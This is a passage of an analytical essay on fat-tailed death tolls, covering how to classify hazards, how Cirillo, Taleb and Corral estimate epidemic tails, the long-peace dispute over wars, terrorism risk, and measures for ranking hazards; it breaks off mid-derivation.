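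Earthquakes are harder to classify this way. Corral and Font-Clos explain that each extra unit of magnitude makes an earthquake about ten times rarer and multiplies its energy by about 32, which gives energy a power law with a tail exponent of about 0.67. They model the rupture as a branching process, in which one slipping patch of a fault may set off others, so the branching happens in the fault rather than among the victims. The tail for energy can't be used as the tail for deaths, because where people live and how they build can matter more than the physics of the earthquake. The magnitude 9 Tōhoku earthquake released about 1,000 times as much energy as the magnitude 7 earthquake in Haiti, but the Haiti earthquake killed roughly 15 times as many people.

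### Hazards that are easy to misclassify

Taleb classes smoking, like diabetes, as thin-tailed. Lists of chronic causes of death usually include smoking and often include drug overdoses. Yet people start smoking because their friends smoke, and they often first get drugs from someone they know. A smoker's death doesn't lead others to start, and may well discourage the smoker's family, but the habit spreads while the smoker is alive. Overdoses also have common causes, since a single change in what dealers sell can endanger every user in a region. Overdose deaths in the United States have risen several-fold since the late 1990s, which no Poisson model with a fixed rate could explain.

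The formula α = s/r contains no unit of time, so deaths from a habit can in principle have as fat a tail as deaths from a virus. Suppose deaths from some drug double every eight years and each year brings a 10 percent chance that the growth ends. The tail exponent is then about 1.15, lower than in the Ebola example, where growth stops sooner. But the drug deaths grow much more slowly, by 9 percent a year, and would need 80 years to grow a thousandfold. Most of the original users would have died of other causes by then. Taleb's newspaper question excludes smoking mostly because of this difference in speed, since it includes the word "suddenly". Treating overdoses as thin-tailed is reasonable for next year's budget but unsafe for a 30-year forecast.

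Not all contagious hazards are fat-tailed. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith (2013), in *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity from the Size Distribution of Stuttering Chains*, study diseases that spread between people too weakly to sustain an epidemic, such as Nipah virus, H5N1 bird flu and monkeypox. Using surveillance data from the Democratic Republic of Congo in the early 1980s, they estimate that a monkeypox patient infected 0.30 others on average, with a 95 percent interval from 0.21 to 0.42.

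Some patients infect far more people than others, which makes long chains of infection more common for the same average number of infections per patient. With the unevenness that Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith estimated, the cut-off size works out at about five cases, compared with two if every patient were equally infectious, so the tail is still thin. Bar-Yam worries that the number of people one patient infects might follow a power law, since a masseuse or a politician touches far more people than most of us do. If he is right, an R below 1 gives no protection from large outbreaks, because one patient could start one in a single step. But he drew his curve to illustrate the idea and did not fit it to Ebola cases, and such extremes are less likely for a disease that needs contact with bodily fluids than for an airborne one.

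A better reason for caution is that R can change. Cases of monkeypox in people had risen 20-fold since smallpox was eradicated, and Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith wanted to know whether the virus had become better at spreading between humans or was only jumping from animals more often. In 2022 a different strain did spread from person to person around the world. Other diseases have an R below 1 only because people keep working to control them. If measles has an R0 of 10 and 95 percent of a town is immune, R is 0.5 and outbreaks die out. A classification of measles based on the town's quiet years would reflect its vaccination programme, because R would rise to 1.5 if immunity dropped to 85 percent.

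Small doubts about R, the average number of people each case infects, therefore matter a lot. If there is even a 1 in 1,000 chance that a contained virus has adapted so that its R is well above 1, nearly all the risk of a very large outbreak comes from that possibility, just as any doubling of drownings would come from a change in the underlying rate.

### Questions for sorting a hazard

1. Does one death, or the thing that caused it, raise anyone else's chance of dying? It helps to name what passes from person to person, which may be a habit and not a germ.
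2. Can a single failure reach many people at once? If so, how many people are within its reach?
3. If the harm spreads, how many further cases does each one cause on average? If the answer is below 1, what keeps it there, and could that fail?
4. How fast does the harm grow compared with how fast people can stop it, and does stopping it get harder as it grows?
5. Over what period does the toll count? Growth that is negligible in a year may dominate a century.
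6. What would end the growth if nobody intervened? The limit may be the number of people still susceptible, the number who use a product or the population of a valley, and it may lie far above anything in the record.

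## Estimating the tail from an incomplete record: epidemics over 2,500 years

Analysts can infer from how a hazard kills that its tail is probably fat, but rarely how fat. To estimate that, they fit a curve to the tolls of past events. The estimate depends most on the largest events, which are also the least likely to appear in the record. Even 2,500 years of epidemics, for example, include only a few dozen large tolls.

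### Why most samples give too low an average

Taleb's example, in which 92 percent of observations fall below the true average, fits a Pareto distribution with a tail exponent α of about 1.12. If the minimum is 1, the average is α/(α − 1), or 9.3, and the chance of exceeding it is 9.3^(−1.12), about 8 percent. (An exact 80/20 split needs an α of 1.16, which puts 90 percent below the average.)

Suppose someone estimates this average from 72 observations. The share of the true average that comes from values above x is x^(−(α−1)), so values above 63 account for 61 percent of it. But half of all samples of 72 contain no value above 63, and those samples average about 3.7, well under half the true figure. The other half average about 15, mainly because a few of them contain a huge value. The estimates would therefore average out to the true figure over many samples, but we have only one history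 to sample.

More data would help, but slowly. Taleb estimates that matching the stability of an average of 30 observations from a bell curve takes at least 10¹¹ observations from an 80/20 Pareto distribution. With an α of 1.12, halving the typical error takes about 640 times as many observations, compared with four times for a bell curve. If α is 1 or less, the distribution has no finite average unless the toll has an upper limit.

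### Cirillo and Taleb's 72 epidemics

Cirillo and Taleb collected 72 epidemics that each killed more than 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to the first months of COVID-19. Historians' estimates vary widely (17 to 100 million for the Spanish flu), so the main analysis uses the middle of each range. The median toll is 76,000 and the average is 4.9 million. The Black Death, at 137.5 million, accounts for 39 percent of the total deaths, and without it the average drops to 3.0 million. COVID-19 appears with only 133,500 deaths because the paper dates from April 2020.

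The first test is a *maximum-to-sum plot*, which shows the largest toll so far divided by the total so far after each epidemic. If the distribution has a finite average, this ratio goes to zero as the record grows. With the epidemics in date order, the ratio is 65 percent just after the Black Death and still 39 percent after another 61 epidemics. For 72 draws from an exponential distribution, it would average about 7 percent. This is strong evidence against a thin tail but weaker evidence for an infinite average, because the ratio also falls very slowly for a power law whose average is barely finite.

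To respect the limit of world population, Cirillo and Taleb use a transformation that they had developed for deaths in war. They replace each toll y with

$$z = L - H \ln\left(\frac{H-y}{H-L}\right)$$

where L is the smallest toll they consider and H is the world's population, 7.7 billion. This hardly changes any toll on record, and the Black Death's 137.5 million becomes about 139 million. But a toll of half the world's population becomes 5.3 billion, and a toll of everybody becomes infinite. Because z has no upper limit, they can fit an ordinary power-law tail to it and convert the result back into deaths afterwards.

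They fit the tail only to tolls above a threshold u of 200,000, which leaves 25 epidemics. For these they use the *generalized Pareto distribution*, the standard curve for values above a high threshold:

$$P(Z > z \mid Z > u) = \left(1 + \frac{\xi (z-u)}{\beta}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

Here β sets the scale and ξ is 1/α. At sizes well above β/ξ, the curve becomes a power law. They estimate β at 1.17 million and ξ at 1.62, so α is about 0.62. Corral (2024), in *Moments of undersampled distributions*, quotes the same ξ and threshold from the version published in *Nature Physics*.

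Cirillo and Taleb tested this estimate on 10,000 copies of the data in which every toll could move by up to 20 percent, and on another 10,000 in which they dropped up to seven epidemics at random. The copies consistently gave a ξ above 1. These tests cover errors in the table, but not chance variation in which epidemics occurred. The standard error of 0.52 measures that variation, and two standard errors either side of 1.62 allow any α from about 0.4 to 1.7. The data are therefore compatible with a finite average even without a cap. Cirillo and Taleb concede in a footnote that more data might show the average of z to be finite, though they prefer to treat it as infinite. Taleb (2020) described the exponent as "patently" below 1, but 25 epidemics are too few to support so strong a claim.

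### The shadow mean and the choice of a cap

Converting the fitted tail back into deaths gives the *shadow mean*, the average toll that the fit implies when it includes large epidemics that haven't happened yet. Cirillo and Taleb report a shadow mean of 20.1 million for epidemics above the threshold, compared with a recorded average of 13.9 million. With smaller epidemics included, the shadow mean is 7 million and the recorded average is 4.9 million.

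The 20.1 million looks too low for the curve they fitted. With their ξ and β, the average of all tolls above 200,000 is about 57 million after the conversion. Their formula gives about 20.1 million with a smaller scale parameter, 212,000, which they derive to describe all 72 epidemics instead of only the largest 25. If they used that value, 20.1 million is the average for all 72 and should be compared with 4.9 million. The record would then understate the average about fourfold, instead of by the third they report.

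The cap matters as much as this. Corral objects that nothing about epidemics justifies the particular transformation, and he tries several others. All of his models use a plain power law that starts at 200,000 deaths with an α of 0.62, and they differ only in what happens near the upper limit, which he sets at 8 billion. (The plain power law is also why his figure for Cirillo and Taleb's transformation differs from theirs.)

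| What limits the toll | Average toll above 200,000 |
|---|---|
| Tolls above 8 billion count as exactly 8 billion | 29.9 million |
| Cirillo and Taleb's transformation | 26.5 million |
| The power law stops at 8 billion | 18.3 million |
| Exponential decline with a scale of 4 billion | 12.5 million |
| Exponential decline with a scale of 800 million | 6.6 million |
| Exponential decline with a scale of 80 million | 2.7 million |
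| Average in the record | 14.0 million |

Cirillo and Taleb's transformation gives a higher average than a power law cut off at 8 billion, even though they present it as a gentle way of imposing the limit. Corral traces this to the probability that an uncapped power law would give to tolls above 8 billion. The transformation moves all of that probability to just below 8 billion, where nearly everyone dies. In the top row, for example, epidemics that kill the entire population contribute about 11.5 million of the 29.9 million average.

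Corral is right that the record doesn't support this. He expects the real limit to be far below the world's population, because in simple models of contagion the largest outbreaks grow much more slowly than the population they spread through. But his lowest figures are also hard to believe. An exponential decline with a scale of 80 million begins below the death toll of the Black Death and gives an average toll only one fifth of the recorded average.

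More careful statistics can't settle which cap is right, because the models in the top three rows hardly differ below a billion deaths. Only a larger epidemic could help to tell them apart, and Corral puts the chance that a record of 72 epidemics contains one at about 1 percent. That figure assumes that the power law holds down to 1,000 deaths, which implies that only about three of the 72 epidemics should have killed more than 200,000. In fact, 25 did, and calculating from those 25 instead raises the chance to about 12 percent. That is still unlikely, and a single epidemic of that size wouldn't identify the right cap.

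Corral concludes that calculating averages is pointless and that people should measure risk in other ways. This seems too strong. A government that divides money between epidemics and heart disease needs some figure for expected deaths, and if statisticians decline to give a range, officials will probably use the average from recent years.

### Power law or log-normal

In his first response to Cirillo and Taleb, *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020), Corral questioned whether the tail is a power law. He accepted that the data may be compatible with one, but objected that they are also compatible with other curves.

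He also pointed out gaps in the record. Cirillo and Taleb's table has no epidemics between 426 BC and AD 165, or between 737 and 1331, and only 11 of the 72 began before 1400. Chroniclers were presumably more likely to write down a plague that emptied cities than one that killed 5,000 people. If so, the recorded tolls are too large on average and the number of epidemics is too small. Dropping epidemics at random, as Cirillo and Taleb did, can't test for this, because the missing ones are not a random selection. The gaps could also make the tail look fatter than it was, if epidemics that killed 300,000 people dropped out of the record more often than those that killed 30 million.

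Corral fitted a plain power law and got an exponent of about 0.34, which rose as he raised the cut-off. The exponent also rises for the tolls in Cirillo and Taleb's table, from about 0.4 with a cut-off of 200,000 deaths to about 0.6 with a cut-off of 1 million. The second figure depends on rounding, because the table puts four epidemics at exactly 1 million deaths, and if they killed slightly fewer, the exponent is 0.48. A true power law has the same exponent at every cut-off. The generalized Pareto curve allows for a bend at moderate sizes, which is how Cirillo and Taleb could get 0.62 with a cut-off of 200,000.

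A log-normal distribution also steepens like this, and it keeps steepening at every size, so its average is finite without any cap. Corral found that it fits the epidemics as well as a power law does, and in 2024 he wrote that it fits better. But his log-normal still has a large average toll, about 109 million deaths for epidemics that kill more than a million people. The average for those epidemics is 21 million in the sample and infinite under his power law.

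So the disagreement has little effect on the claim that a huge sudden toll would come from a multiplicative hazard, because both curves are subexponential. Both curves also put the true average far above the recorded one, which supports the claim that past averages don't measure the hazard accurately.

Expected deaths, however, depend heavily on the estimated average toll. Since 1700 there have been about three epidemics a century that killed at least a million people. At that rate, an average of 21 million deaths per epidemic means about 630,000 deaths a year, while an average of 109 million means about 3.3 million. An uncapped power law gives no figure, and the figure from a capped one depends on the cap.

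### How often extreme epidemics come

Expected deaths also depend on how often epidemics occur. *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) estimates that frequency separately from severity. It measures an epidemic's *intensity*, meaning its deaths per year divided by the world's population at the time, which avoids choosing a cap on the total toll. The main dataset has 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, 182 of them with known death tolls. A generalized Pareto curve with a tail exponent of 0.71 fits the intensities well over almost four orders of magnitude.

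The Spanish flu killed 5.7 people per thousand per year. Under the fitted curve, a given epidemic has about a 0.35 percent chance of being at least that intense. The yearly chance of such an epidemic also depends on how many epidemics there are. Around 1918 it was 1.1 percent, or once in 91 years, which implies roughly three epidemics a year. At the 2000 to 2019 rate of about 0.7 epidemics a year, it is 0.25 percent, or once in 400 years. The drop is entirely due to fewer epidemics, because Marani and colleagues assume that the distribution of intensity has not changed. They warn that if new diseases emerged three times as often, which they consider consistent with recent trends, the interval would shrink to 127 years.

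Marani and colleagues use COVID-19's recorded deaths up to mid-2021 to estimate a recurrence time of 59 years. At that rate, the chance of at least one such pandemic in a century is 82 percent. They also give a 38 percent chance of experiencing a similar pandemic in a lifetime, but that figure is for a pandemic eight times as intense, their allowance for what might have happened without lockdowns and contact tracing.

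These intervals don't translate directly into death tolls, because a slow epidemic can kill many people at low intensity. In Cirillo and Taleb's table, HIV/AIDS killed 30 million people over a century, or 300,000 a year, about an eighth of the yearly rate for early COVID-19. A fitted curve can also be extended far beyond its data. In a conference abstract, Marani and colleagues estimate that a pandemic that kills most of humanity would come once in less than 12,000 years, even if a vaccine or treatment arrives within a year. Such a pandemic would be about 90 times as intense as the Spanish flu, the worst in their record, so the estimate depends on the assumption that the same power law continues that far.

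Narrowing the record to one disease avoids mixing medieval plague with modern influenza. *Pandemic risk*, an economic study, calibrates its exceedance curve only on past influenza pandemics and takes the area under the curve as the expected severity. This leaves even fewer events for fitting the curve. Severity may also change over time within a single disease. *An extended period of elevated influenza mortality risk follows the main waves* models yearly influenza deaths with a capped Pareto distribution whose tail can thin gradually after each pandemic.

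### Old tolls in a larger world with better medicine

The Antonine Plague killed about 7.5 million people in the second century, 3.7 percent of everyone alive. The same share of today's population would be 283 million. Cirillo and Taleb list both figures and say that their conclusions hold for either. The tail is fat in both cases, but scaling every toll in their table to the modern population raises the average from 4.9 million to about 85 million. The Black Death becomes 2.7 billion deaths and the Plague of Justinian 2.2 billion, together four fifths of the scaled total. Scaling changes the average by a factor of 17, more than replacing the recorded average with Corral's log-normal one does.

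The argument for scaling is that a contagious disease can reach more people in a larger population. This makes most sense for pandemics that crossed continents, and much less for local ones. The plague of Athens killed about 88,000 people, which scaling raises to 13.4 million, more than the population of modern Greece. If outbreaks grow more slowly than population, as Corral argues, full scaling also overstates the tolls. But leaving them unscaled assumes that the Black Death would have killed the same number of people in a world 20 times as populous. A defensible estimate for the large pandemics lies somewhere between the scaled and unscaled tolls, and a careful analyst would calculate both.

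Modern medicine is the obvious reason to discount the old tolls. Antibiotics can now treat plague, which caused the two largest tolls in the scaled record. Marani and colleagues leave out epidemics after 1945 because vaccines and treatments interfere with the natural course of a disease. Their 400-year interval for another Spanish flu therefore combines today's frequency of epidemics with the severity of epidemics before modern drugs.

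But the record still has some use. If we remove the Black Death, the Plague of Justinian and the third plague pandemic from Cirillo and Taleb's table, the Spanish flu alone makes up 44 percent of the remaining deaths, so one event still dominates. COVID-19 killed more than 3.5 million people in 72 weeks despite modern hospitals.

Better treatment also has a limited effect on a fat tail. Suppose medicine saves nine in ten of the people each epidemic would have killed. An epidemic then has to be ten times as large to reach a given toll. With an α of 0.62, epidemics with that toll become only about four times rarer (10^0.62 is 4.2), and α itself doesn't change. Quarantines and vaccines that end outbreaks early can reduce the risk further, because they can also raise α.

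### Reporting a range of tails

Since 25 large epidemics can't determine the tail, anyone who uses them should report several tails and show where they disagree. The table does this for Cirillo and Taleb's curve, with ξ at their estimate and one standard error either side. It gives the chance that an epidemic that kills at least a million people goes on to kill many more. (It keeps β fixed for simplicity, whereas a full analysis would vary the two together.)

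| Tail | At least 10 million | At least 100 million | At least 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ξ = 1.10 (α = 0.91) | 20% | 2.7% | 0.3% |
| ξ = 1.62 (α = 0.62) | 30% | 7.5% | 1.8% |
| ξ = 2.14 (α = 0.47) | 39% | 13% | 4.6% |
| Recorded epidemics | 6 of 18 | 1 of 18 | 0 of 18 |

The highest estimate is about twice the lowest at 10 million deaths, five times the lowest at 100 million, and about 14 times the lowest at a billion. A planner can use the estimates for 10 million deaths with some confidence but should treat those for a billion as rough guesses. The average toll varies so much from one study to the next because it depends heavily on the estimates for a billion deaths.

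Analysts should give a range of estimates that includes a log-normal as well as power laws. They should also state what cap each average assumes, whether the tolls are scaled to today's population, and how many epidemics they expect per century. The dispute over the tail matters for a decision only if the decision changes across these estimates, in which case the decision-maker should know which assumption changed it.

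## Reading a quiet period: wars and terrorism

No war since 1945 has killed as many people as the Second World War, and in most years terrorists kill few Americans. A quiet period like this could mean that a hazard has become less dangerous or that the next large event hasn't happened yet.

A quiet period is stronger evidence that the danger has fallen when it is long compared with the usual gap between events. Suppose wars of a certain size start at random, once in 100 years on average. If nothing changes, the chance of 70 years without one is e^−0.7, or about 50 percent. If such wars have become impossible, the chance is 100 percent. So 70 quiet years can at most double the odds that the danger has gone, and they multiply the odds that it has halved by only 1.4. But if the wars used to come every ten years on average, 70 quiet years would be strong evidence of a change, because the chance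 of so long a gap without one would be less than 1 in 1,000.

### The dispute over the long peace

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that many kinds of violence have declined. One chapter covers the *long peace*, John Gaddis's name for the rarity of wars between great powers and between developed states since 1945. In *The Decline of Violent Conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb reject both the long peace and the wider drop in violence as statistically invalid.

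Their full analysis, a chapter in Taleb's book, covers armed conflicts over the past 2,000 years. They split any conflict longer than 25 years into several, so the Mongol invasions count more than once. They fit the tail with the method they later used for epidemics. For conflicts that killed more than 50,000 people, the tail exponent is about 0.63 for the recorded deaths and 0.53 after scaling each toll to the 2015 world population.

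Among conflicts with a scaled toll above 10,000, the average toll is 9.1 million in the record and 31 million under the fitted curve. As with epidemics, this estimate depends on the cap. When Cirillo and Taleb cut the curve off at the world's population, the average is 18.8 million, about twice the recorded one. The curve also fits the largest wars poorly. It predicts larger wars than any on record, and they report that it passes a standard test once they drop the two largest events. They suggest that a war of the predicted size may still come, but the fit would also be poor if the largest wars were rarer than the curve predicts.

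Cirillo and Taleb's case against the long peace rests mainly on the gaps between wars. Conflicts that killed more than 10 million people came 102 years apart on average. Cirillo and Taleb treat the gaps as memoryless, meaning that a long wait makes the next war neither more nor less likely. They would want to wait three times the average gap, or about 300 years for wars like the two world wars, before claiming a decline, because a gap that long has a 5 percent chance (e⁻³) of occurring even if the underlying rate of war hasn't changed.

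The gaps between wars are less regular than this reasoning assumes. If wars arrived at a constant rate, gaps would differ from the mean by about 74 percent of the mean on average, or 75 years here. The paper's table gives a difference of 144 years, and the gaps are also too uneven for wars of every other size listed. Either large wars come in clusters, or the records of older centuries are missing some. A constant rate over 2,000 years is therefore doubtful, although clustering would also make long quiet spells more common.

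Taleb also quotes the historian H. T. Buckle, who wrote in the 1850s that war was steadily declining and noted that his country had recently been at peace for nearly forty years. Both world wars followed within a century. The example is a good warning, but Taleb chose it knowing that those wars had followed.

### How unusual the quiet is

Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, tested the long peace on a shorter and more reliable record, the battle deaths in 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. He didn't scale deaths to population. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, explains that scaling would mean assuming, for example, that doubling Canada's population makes a war in Yemen deadlier. In Cirillo and Taleb's data, tolls seem to rise over the centuries, but they seem to fall when scaled to population.

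The 51 largest wars fit a power law with a tail exponent of 0.53. Clauset reports it as 1.53, which is the exponent for the probability of a single size. He calls a war large if it is in the top quarter by battle deaths, with at least 26,625. Nineteen large wars began between 1823 and 1939, one every 6.2 years, but only five began between 1940 and 2003, one every 12.8 years.

To see whether chance could explain the difference, he simulated histories in which the odds of a war being large never change. Each kept the real starting dates and gave every war a size drawn at random from the record. Of these histories, 62 percent included a 64-year stretch with five or fewer large wars. Even a period as violent as 1914 to 1939, with ten large wars in 27 years or less, appeared in 11 percent.

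The 62 percent figure is the chance of a quiet stretch anywhere in the 181 years, but Pinker's claim is about the years after 1945. If large wars start independently at the average rate for the whole record, 8.5 of them would be expected in 64 years, and the chance of five or fewer is about 15 percent. At the pre-1940 rate, that chance is about 6 percent. The 62 percent figure is the right one if people picked out these years only because they were quiet, but the two lower figures are fairer if there was an independent reason to expect a change in 1945, such as nuclear weapons. Luck could explain the long peace under any of these figures, but at 6 percent the period would not be typical.

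Clauset estimates that the post-war pattern would have to last another 100 to 140 years to become a statistically significant trend. Even with no large wars after 2003, it would reach significance only a few decades sooner. If the risk hasn't changed, the chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War in the next 100 years is 43 percent.

Clauset's data don't support his further conclusion that any change since 1945 can't have been dramatic. If large wars start at random, five in 64 years are compatible with any underlying rate from one every 5.5 years to one every 39 years (a 95 percent interval). The rate could have stayed the same or fallen sixfold. At least one more large war has started since, with Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. At the pace of the long peace, we would expect about two between 2003 and 2026, so that war alone doesn't break the pattern.

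Other statisticians have used the data to estimate when a change occurred. Céline Cunen objected, according to the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), that Clauset looked for a break only in 1945. In *Statistical sightings of better angels*, Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020) modelled the full distribution of battle deaths and found that it most likely changed for the better in 1950. The date is uncertain, as an earlier analysis, described in PRIO's *The Long Peace Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War*, gave 1965, and Nils Lid Hjort told Apollon that 1945 was also possible.

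Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2020), in *Change point analysis of historical battle deaths*, also found changes, using different methods. The preprint, *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (2019), dates them to around the 1830s, 1910, 1950 and 1994. The world wars fall between the 1910 and 1950 changes, so the peace that followed may have been a return to more ordinary conditions after an exceptionally violent period.

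These results are better evidence for a decline than Clauset's test is against one, because a test that would need another century of data could easily miss a real change. But they concern the distribution of battle deaths in general, which would change if the typical war became smaller after 1950, even if the chance of a war that kills tens of millions stayed the same.

### Evidence other than death counts

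In *Fooled by Belligerence*, Pinker answers an earlier, shorter paper by Taleb. He says that the long peace describes the past, that his book repeatedly denies that major wars are impossible, and that he never claimed a change in the average toll. He then gives reasons to think the peace is more than luck. Great powers and developed states have practically stopped fighting each other. They conscript fewer people, for shorter periods, and spend a smaller share of their economies on the military. Their governments no longer plan wars against one another. Scholars had noticed many of these changes more than 30 years before he wrote, so they were not invented later to explain a lucky run.

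This kind of evidence avoids the problem of long gaps between world wars, because a historian can observe conscription every year. Clauset told Nautilus that a model with information about where wars were fought, by whom and why might need less time than the 100 to 140 years his own model needs. One of Pinker's signs, the near disappearance of territorial conquest, has weakened now that Russia has annexed parts of Ukraine.

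Pinker also accepts that war could be less likely than before while the worst possible war has become more destructive, and that nobody can combine the two into a single figure for expected damage. Taleb replies elsewhere in his book that it is incoherent to say violence has dropped but the risk of extreme events perhaps has not, because the average includes those events. He is right if "violence" means expected deaths, but if it means what people lived through between 1945 and 2011, Pinker can measure it by counting.

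How wars escalate also affects what we can infer from a quiet period. In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) divided each year's battle deaths by the previous year's, for wars between 1946 and 2008. In civil wars, deaths were about as likely to rise tenfold, or even a hundredfold, as to fall by the same factor. Civil wars tended to calm down once they became very large, but wars between states remained at risk of escalating further. The evidence on wars between states is thin, with 97 yearly changes from 18 wars.

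War is a multiplicative hazard because the next year's deaths scale with the current year's. Most of Pinker's evidence concerns how often developed states start wars with each other. If they start half as many, the chance of an enormous war between them halves, but any war that starts can grow as before, so the tail exponent stays the same.

### Bathtubs and terrorists

In 2017 the *New York Times* columnist Nicholas Kristof wrote that in most years ladders, bathtubs, stairs and lightning each kill far more Americans than Muslim terrorists do. Justin Fox replied in Bloomberg View with three objections. Terrorists attack the political order as well as their victims, so the harm goes beyond the deaths. Bathtubs, unlike terrorists, are useful. Household accidents are many small, unrelated events, while terrorism has a fat tail, so even 50 years of data may be a poor guide to the next year.

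Only the fat-tail objection is statistical. The other two would be just as strong if terrorists killed exactly 50 people every year. Kristof's statement is probably true as worded, but most of the deaths occur in the few years that "most years" excludes.

A long-run average includes the years with major attacks. In *The curse of the Black Swan*, Mueller and Stewart (2016) estimate that an American's chance of being killed by a terrorist is about one in four million a year, including the attacks of 11 September 2001, or about 80 deaths a year in a country of 320 million. They conclude that no American can rationally justify personal worry about dying in an attack, which seems right as a statement about one person's risk.

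The figure is less reliable for a government, because most of the deaths behind it happened on one morning and it can't include attacks that haven't happened. A 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 100,000 people would add 100 expected deaths a year and more than double the total.

Mueller and Stewart ask whether a shocking event is a *harbinger*, which shows that people had underestimated the risk, or an *aberration*, which is unlikely to recur. They think outliers are usually aberrations. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, American intelligence agencies expected a second, more devastating wave. By 2016, hardly any terrorist act anywhere had done even a tenth as much damage as those attacks. The Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023 killed about 1,200 people, four tenths as many as died on September 11.

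Whether that holds for terrorism depends on how heavy the tail of its death tolls is. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 attacks over several decades killed at least 10 people each, and their tolls follow a power law. With a tail exponent of 2, the chance that at least one of them killed 3,000 or more is about 1 percent. With an exponent of 1.6 it is 10 percent, and with 1.2 it is 66 percent. The same attack is very unlikely with the highest exponent and more likely than not with the lowest, so the 15 years after it can't settle the question without an estimate of the exponent.

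Anderson (2017), in *The Bathtub Fallacy and Risks of Terrorism*, objects that comparing average risks rules out cost-benefit analysis from the start, because no security measure could look worthwhile against odds of one in four million. The objection is fair to raise against Kristof's comparison but weaker against Mueller and Stewart, who want governments to weigh the probability and consequences of an attack against the cost of each measure.

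They also argue that much of the harm from terrorism comes from the response. A bomb on an Air India flight in 1985 killed 280 Canadians, about the same share of Canada's population as the United States lost in the September 11 attacks of 2001. Canada tightened airport security and opened a police investigation. The United States invaded Afghanistan, and advocates of a war with Iraq used the attacks as an opportunity to start one. As with other multiplicative hazards, an attack can therefore lead to many times more deaths than it causes directly, but with terrorism the government under attack has some choice about how far the harm spreads.

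### Whether vigilance explains the low counts

Taleb also responds to people who cite the low counts by arguing that terrorism kills few people because it gets so much attention, and that it could go out of control if vigilance relaxed. This is possible, just as measles can be rare in a town because its residents are vaccinated. But while epidemiologists can measure immunity, nobody can measure how many attacks an unprotected country would suffer, so the evidence has to be indirect.

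Failed plots are one source of evidence on how much security reduces deaths. Someone who claims that deaths would be 100 times higher without security implies that it stops 99 plots in 100, so the police should know of about 99 failed plots for every successful attack. These have to be plots that could have worked, so one whose only bomb came from an undercover agent should count for little.

Deterrence is harder to see, because people who give up on an attack don't get arrested. But those who still want to kill can look for an easier target, and most shops, trains and streets have little protection. If airports were safe only because of their guards and scanners, attacks should move to these places. When there are few attacks on protected and unprotected targets alike, the likelier explanation is that few people are both willing and able to carry them out. (This doesn't test intelligence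 work, since watching a suspect protects every target at once.)

It also helps to look at times when protection changed, or failed to change, for reasons unrelated to the threat. Comparing countries is less useful, because those with more terrorism usually spend more on stopping it. Mueller and Stewart note that after a bomb in the luggage compartment destroyed an American airliner over Lockerbie in 1988, the United States took 13 years to introduce a comprehensive programme for X-raying checked bags. No other American airliner was brought down by such a bomb in that time. This is some evidence that the lack of X-rays mattered less than people might have feared, but 13 years is a short time in which to judge the risk of such a rare event.

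Without tests like these, the vigilance argument can justify any amount of spending. Its supporters can credit the spending when attacks are rare and call for more when attacks become common. Pinker similarly complains that forecasters of catastrophe can always answer a failed prediction by telling people to wait. He blames worst-case thinking for the Iraq War and much of the American military budget. Mueller and Stewart add that governments find it hard to withdraw even a measure that does little for its cost, because any cut seems to make people less safe.

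Even where vigilance keeps deaths low, that only justifies security in general, but governments buy security one measure at a time. Police work could prevent hundreds of deaths a year while the newest airport scanner prevents none. Anyone who defends the scanner should be able to say what they would expect to see if it didn't work.

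## Ranking hazards by average toll and by the chance of an extreme toll

Analysts can rank hazards once they have even a rough estimate of each one's tail, but the order depends on whether they compare average tolls or the chances of an extreme toll. Two people who agree on every fact about heart disease and epidemics can still rank them differently.

In *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential* (2025), Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues graph a hypothetical example in which a steady disease and a one-year pandemic average roughly the same number of deaths a year over about seven years. A health ministry could use that average to decide how many nurses it needs for the steady disease. If it staffed for the pandemic in the same way, it would have far too few nurses during the pandemic year and too many in the other years.

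### Four measures and their uses

A hazard's *expected deaths* are its long-run average deaths per year, which is also how many lives a year we would save on average by eliminating it. Expected deaths can be added across hazards, while the other measures generally can't. If one cause has 20 million expected deaths a year and another has 2 million, the two together have 22 million, whether or not they are related.

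The *exceedance probability* of a stated toll is useful to people concerned about a particular threshold, such as the number of deaths at which food supplies would fail. It ignores how far a toll goes past that threshold, so if the threshold is 200 million deaths, an epidemic that kills 201 million people counts the same as one that kills everybody.

The *100-year toll* starts from a probability instead. It is the toll that any given year has a 1 percent chance of exceeding. This is the natural measure for building defences, and Cirillo and Taleb mention that Dutch engineers studied the highest sea levels, not the average ones, to decide how high their dykes should be. The name is a little misleading, because such tolls don't arrive on schedule. If the yearly chance is p and never changes, the chance of at least one in y years is

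$$1-(1-p)^y$$

which comes to 63 percent for a 100-year toll over a century. Small yearly chances build up quickly. Madhav and colleagues estimate a 4.2 percent chance each year of a respiratory pandemic that kills at least 10 million people, which means 35 percent over ten years and 66 percent over 25.

*Expected shortfall* is the average toll in the worst years, such as the worst 1 percent. It is useful for someone who wants to know how bad a very bad year would be. Cirillo and Taleb's shadow mean is a measure of this type because it averages only the epidemics above a threshold.

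### A worked comparison

Suppose a chronic cause kills 20 million people in an average year, and its yearly totals follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 250,000. Suppose also that each year has a 1 in 10 chance of starting an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The epidemic tolls follow a power law with a tail exponent of 0.6, and any toll above 8 billion counts as exactly 8 billion. (All the deaths in an epidemic count towards the year it starts.)

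For any toll x between 100,000 and 8 billion, the yearly chance of a larger epidemic is

$$P(X > x) = 0.1 \times \left(\frac{x}{100{,}000}\right)^{-0.6}$$

A toll of 200 million is 2,000 times the minimum. Since 2,000^(−0.6) is about 0.0105, the yearly chance of exceeding that toll is about 0.1 percent, or 1 in 960. The 100-year toll is the one for which the formula equals 0.01. It is 4.6 million, which is 10^(1/0.6), or 46, times the minimum.

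The average toll of an epidemic is the minimum plus the area under the exceedance curve between the minimum L and the cap H:

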